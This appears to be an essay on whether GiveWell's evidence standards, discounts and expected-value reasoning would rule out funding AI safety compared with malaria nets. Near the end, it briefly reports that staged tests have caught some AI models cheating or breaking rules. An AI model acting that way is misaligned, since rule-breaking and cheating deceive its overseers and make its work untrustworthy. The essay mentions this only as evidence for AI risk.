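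But AI could also kill people alive today, including the children GiveWell is trying to save. Some effective altruists therefore argue that AI safety is a global health issue.

A rough calculation shows why they take this seriously. There are about 8 billion people, so cutting the chance that AI kills everyone by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. At the rough figure of $5,000 per life that Hassenfeld gave in 2021, GiveWell would need $40 million to save that many. So if $40 million of AI safety work reduces the risk by more than one in a million, it saves more lives on average than the same money spent on malaria nets, even without counting future generations. It is very hard to know whether it does, and much of the disagreement is about how far to trust such estimates.

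Some people do believe the risk is high. Karnofsky, for example, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that things had roughly a 50/50 chance of going well even if people remained reckless, though a bad outcome would not necessarily mean that everyone dies.

Hassenfeld could reply that none of this affects the division of labour. Even if AI threatens people alive today, it may be best for some people to work on AI while GiveWell works on malaria. The objection only removes one way of distinguishing the two causes.

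Malaria nets would still do a lot of good even if the risk from AI were high. Suppose that a net saves a child who would live another 60 years if AI caused no catastrophe, and that there is a 10% chance of AI killing everyone in 15 years. The child can then expect to live 55.5 more years, only 7.5% fewer. Even if the chance were 50%, the child could expect 37.5 more years. Without the net, the child would die of malaria long before the outcome of work on AI risk was known.

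## Evidence standards and speculative causes

GiveWell's estimates involve a lot of judgment, even for malaria nets, so its standards of evidence don't necessarily rule out AI risk. Many people assume they do because GiveWell became known for nets and randomised trials. If they did, Hassenfeld's division of labour would matter less.

### What $5,000 of bed nets does

Suppose a donor gives $5,000 for nets that cost about $3.77 each. That pays for 1,326 nets. If people use 63% of them, roughly 835 nets are in use, covering about 1,670 people at two people per net. Suppose also that deaths in that group fall from about 12 a year to 11.4, or 0.6 fewer deaths per year. Since nets last longer than a year, the total might come to about one life saved after some further adjustments.

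Nobody on the ground could see this fall of 0.6 deaths, because in a group with about 12 deaths a year, chance alone often moves the number up or down by three or four. GiveWell believes in the effect because of studies done elsewhere. In Rational Reminder's *(Approximately) Optimal Philanthropy*, Hassenfeld said that more than 20 randomised trials show that nets reduce malaria. He also warned of "a huge uncertainty band" around any figure for the cost of averting a death.

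Some of that uncertainty comes from questions the net trials did not address. In Clearer Thinking's *Why it's so hard to have confidence that charities are doing good* (2022), Hassenfeld said each dollar GiveWell sent to malaria probably displaced 40 to 50 cents from other funders. He also said about a third of the estimated benefit came from healthier children doing better later in life, which he called a loose estimate.

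### Discounts for StrongMinds and deworming

GiveWell has to guess more when the evidence is thinner. In the 2023 interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Hassenfeld discussed StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression among women in Uganda through group therapy. The Happier Lives Institute, a smaller and newer charity evaluator, recommends StrongMinds, but GiveWell does not.

Researchers measured the effect of this kind of therapy by asking women about their symptoms afterwards. The women knew whether they had attended, and some may have told the surveyors what they thought the surveyors wanted to hear. GiveWell discounts the measured effect by multiplying it by 0.8 to allow for this, and then by 0.75 because a large programme is unlikely to match the quality of a small trial, which leaves 60% of the original figure. According to Hassenfeld, the Happier Lives Institute applied neither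 discount.

Hassenfeld said he did not know how large either discount should be. For the first, he wondered whether the multiplier should be 90% or 10%. His best guess was that StrongMinds did one to two times as much good per dollar as giving cash, though some colleagues would have doubled that. Even without the two discounts, the colleagues' figure would be less than 7x, below GiveWell's bar of 10x at the time, so the recommendation did not depend on the discounts alone.

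The discount for scale reflects the failure of No Lean Season, a programme that GiveWell funded and once recommended. It gave people in rural Bangladesh a small payment to look for work in cities when there was no harvest. Several trials had found large benefits. Hassenfeld recalled on Rational Reminder that those trials had reached perhaps one or two thousand people at a time, while the full programme reached about 100,000. GiveWell supported another trial at the larger scale, which found no increase in migration, and the charity running the programme shut it down.

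GiveWell discounts deworming much more heavily, multiplying one result by 0.1. The strongest evidence comes from one trial from the late 1990s with about 3,000 children. Researchers found that the treated children earned much more as adults, which is puzzling because the short-term health gains were modest. Hassenfeld told Clearer Thinking that deworming probably has little effect, but GiveWell recommended it at the time because the pills are cheap and the benefit might be huge.

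The Happier Lives Institute later pointed out that the income gains seemed to fade over time. GiveWell had treated the decline as noise, but it accepted part of the criticism and lowered its estimate slightly. Hassenfeld said that an earlier correction would have moved a few million dollars to other programmes.

### Measuring wellbeing directly

The institute also thinks GiveWell should measure how people feel about their lives, instead of adding up deaths, illness and income. Its unit is the WELLBY, a one-point rise for one year on a ten-point scale of wellbeing. Hassenfeld agreed that wellbeing mattered and wanted GiveWell to take it into account. But he said wellbeing was harder to measure than deaths, and that some donors might not share the idea of a good life behind this approach. He also said GiveWell's work on weighing health against income was not yet mature.

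The choice of unit can change which programmes look best. Suppose life is worth living only above 3 points. Saving someone who would live at 4 then gains one point a year, as much as raising another person from 4 to 5 for the same length of time. Many people at risk of malaria have hard lives, so on this view therapy can look better than nets.

Hassenfeld distrusted this argument because it seemed to imply that a great many poor people would rather be dead, and he wanted to hear from them first. He told Wiblin and Harris that he was "very suspicious of philosophising" that leads people to act on a very counterintuitive conclusion. But he also wanted GiveWell to stay open to conclusions that seem strange now. He would presumably be just as wary of an argument that puts people who don't exist yet ahead of sick children.

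### Economic growth as a parallel

The interview's other critique is closer to the case for working on AI risk. In 2020 Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead argued that donors could do more good by speeding up economic growth in poor countries than by paying for health programmes. In China, growth that came mostly from policy changes lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty.

Wiblin read out one of their calculations. They assumed that the world has 40,000 economists, who cost about $6 billion a year, and valued China's faster growth after 1977 at $14 trillion. If fifty years of economics had raised the chance that China would change strategy by only 4 percentage points, the expected gain would be $560 billion, against a cost of about $300 billion.

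Arguments for AI safety often take this form too, relying on a small change in the probability of an enormous outcome. Hassenfeld said he was not sure what to make of the comparison. Basic discoveries in economics and discoveries in medicine have had huge effects, but he couldn't tell from this what to fund next.

He objected mainly that there is no clear agreement on what poor countries should do. He also doubted that the field was neglected, since the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and many think tanks work on growth, and he thought pushing a country towards the wrong policy could do harm. When Wiblin suggested campaigning against obvious mistakes such as hyperinflation, Hassenfeld replied that governments making those mistakes were probably the hardest to influence.

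Hassenfeld did not raise these objections about AI, but they apply to it fairly well. Researchers disagree about how to make advanced AI safe, other funders already spend heavily on the problem, and some well-meant work may speed up the development of dangerous AI.

However, Hassenfeld did not think his objections settled the matter, even for growth. GiveWell had talked several times with Lant Pritchett, a leading advocate of the growth argument, and had looked for organisations to fund. Hassenfeld called this work too shallow for such a weighty argument. Ideally, he thought, GiveWell would have spent a year on the question or paid someone else to study it.

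By the same standard, a few plausible objections are not enough to dismiss AI risk. But the years that GiveWell's former staff spent studying AI at Open Philanthropy give GiveWell a better reason not to do its own research on it.

### Why GiveWell distrusts very large estimates

Karnofsky made a more general argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). An expected value is the average of a gamble's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. He was arguing partly against the claim that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because the stakes are so high that any imaginable chance of success is enough.

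He compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The second is the better bet, because three reviews are weak evidence that a restaurant is exceptional. In the same way, a donor should start with a prior, a view of how much good donations usually do, and let a new estimate change it only as far as the evidence justifies.

Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for the post. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is an average of the prior and the estimate. Each counts in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation:

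adjusted value = (prior ÷ p² + estimate ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ p² + 1 ÷ e²)

Here p is the standard deviation of the prior, and e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The table shows the results when the prior and p are both 1.

| Estimate | Standard deviation of its error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 50.5 |
| 100 | 10 | about 2 |
| 100 | 100 | about 1 |

So a rough estimate of 100 can end up below a solid estimate of 10. Karnofsky gave an example in which the error is as large as the estimate itself, and showed that an extravagant claim can then deserve less weight than a modest one. He used this to answer "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if the victim refuses.

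A dispute over deworming shows why Hassenfeld worried about errors. In 2010 the philosopher William MacAskill, then known as Will Crouch, argued that a deworming charity was worth recommending even if it wasted 26% of its money. He relied on a published estimate that deworming bought a year of healthy life for about $3.40. GiveWell then found a spreadsheet error in the source. Hassenfeld recalled on Clearer Thinking that the figure should have been about $341, though other mistakes partly cancelled this one out. Allowing for 26% waste did little to protect against an error that large.

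### What critics answered

Toby Ord, a co-founder of the donor group Giving What We Can, replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting estimates towards a prior. But he thought bell curves, even on a logarithmic scale, were the wrong shape for cases like extinction risk. If extreme results are more common than a bell curve implies, a high estimate should be discounted less.

The table's prior does seem too narrow for charity. GiveWell thinks it has recently funded a programme at 25x cash. If the table's units are multiples of cash, that programme would be 24 standard deviations above average, which is practically impossible under this prior.

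Karnofsky had said that the method also works with logarithms, which measure differences as ratios. Suppose that programmes typically differ from the average by a factor of about three, and that estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten. An estimate of 100 then shrinks to about 2.5, and an estimate of 10,000 to about 6. Both discounts are severe, but the larger estimate now stays above the smaller one. The post gives a good reason to shrink big, uncertain estimates, but whether the biggest deserve almost no weight depends on the assumptions.

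Ord also thought the post blurred the difference between aiming for the highest expected value and calculating it badly. Karnofsky was objecting only to bad calculation. He thought a proper adjustment was usually too hard to put into a formula, so he relied partly on intuition. Thrasymachus (2014), in *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally*, was more hopeful about estimating the discount and concluded that the result supported GiveWell's caution.

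In the same comments, Amodei doubted that he would ever face a real choice between a charity that reduces existential risk and one that fights poverty. He thought most of the proposed extreme technological threats were poorly understood and fairly far off, and he saw the main question as whether anyone could do anything about them yet. He later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky went on to fund AI safety work. The 2011 argument is consistent with such changes of mind, since better evidence makes an estimate more precise. But it would be a mistake to cite the post as Karnofsky's settled view of AI risk.

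### What these tests imply for an AI safety grant

GiveWell does not seem to have published an estimate for an AI safety grant, so any account of how it would judge one is inference. By the rough calculation in the previous section, $40 million of AI safety work would match malaria nets if it cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Suppose supporters of a $40 million grant believe it would cut the chance by one in ten thousand, which would make it 100 times as good as nets. If GiveWell applied all three of its discounts (0.8, 0.75 and 0.1), the grant would still look six times as good as nets.

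Fixed discounts remove the same share of every estimate, so a large enough guess can still be large after the discount. In 2011 Karnofsky criticised people who multiplied doubtful estimates by 1%, 10% or 20% without asking how weak the estimates were. GiveWell's discounts make more sense for deworming and therapy, where there are at least some measurements to discount. The figure of one in ten thousand is a guess, and another careful person might say one in a billion. With that much uncertainty, Karnofsky's 2011 argument would give the estimate far less weight than fixed discounts do.

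In 2011 the case that advanced AI might be dangerous was largely theoretical. By 2026 researchers could put real models in staged situations and watch some of them cheat or break rules. Such tests make the hazard more believable, but they don't show that a particular grant reduces it, just as a count of malaria deaths shows that malaria is dangerous but not that nets work.

A grant could produce some evidence by, for example, funding a new way of training AI models, which researchers could test to see whether the models misbehave less. GiveWell accepts this kind of indirect evidence in health. The trial of New Incentives showed that the share of children vaccinated rose from roughly 60% to 80%, and GiveWell can use other vaccine research to estimate how many deaths that prevents. But nobody has comparable data on how often better test results prevent an AI catastrophe.

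This also makes it hard to learn from mistakes. Hassenfeld told Clearer Thinking that GiveWell's estimate after a week of work is almost always much higher than its estimate three months later, because staff keep finding new ways a programme could fail. A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* (a microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe) argues that very high estimates for AI safety deserve even more doubt, because global health groups get much clearer feedback than AI safety groups and still struggle to make good estimates.

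Hassenfeld also said that GiveWell was best suited to programmes with more than about a 25% chance of impact, and that Open Philanthropy looked for long shots. An AI safety grant might easily have a 25% chance of producing useful research, but its chance of preventing a catastrophe is surely much smaller. GiveWell would therefore probably turn down most AI safety grants if it judged them today, though it might pay for research to improve the estimates.

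### Whether evidence or scope keeps AI out

GiveWell also funds work that trials have not proved. In 2023 Hassenfeld told Wiblin and Harris that it was directing more than $100 million a year outside its top charities, to areas such as water, malnutrition, research and policy. About three-quarters of its money still went to top charities. A year earlier he had called a grant to improve lead regulation in poor countries a risky bet. He said GiveWell treats a 10% chance of 100 units of good as equal to a certainty of 10, and thought it had been a mistake to let people believe it aimed only for high confidence.

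The evidence for even GiveWell's top charities falls short of proof. Several older trials of vitamin A found that it cut child deaths by roughly a quarter, but the largest trial, in India, found almost no effect. GiveWell had to judge whether the older results still applied where it wanted to work.

GiveWell says on its website that it doesn't prioritise causes outside global health and well-being because its capacity is limited and it believes donations to health programmes in poorer countries can do a lot of good. It also concedes that looking for strong evidence can conflict with having the most impact, and that many giving opportunities may be better than the ones it recommends.

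Hassenfeld's views on economic growth and animal welfare suggest that scope matters more than evidence. The evidence on how a donor could speed up growth is weak, but growth is a way of helping poor people, and he thought GiveWell should have studied it more. His stated reason for leaving animal welfare and AI risk to others was that they were already working on these causes, and he did not say that the evidence was too weak in either case.

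GiveWell chose its scope partly on grounds of evidence, starting where results were easiest to check. Hassenfeld also says that its staff tend to be sceptical of long shots, which probably makes them less eager to widen the scope. Other advisers have chosen differently. In its *April news*, Giving What We Can calls AI safety and governance worth considering and lists two funds that support such work among its recommended programmes. Weak evidence would make it hard for an AI safety grant to win GiveWell's money, but GiveWell doesn't consider such grants in the first place because they fall outside its chosen field.
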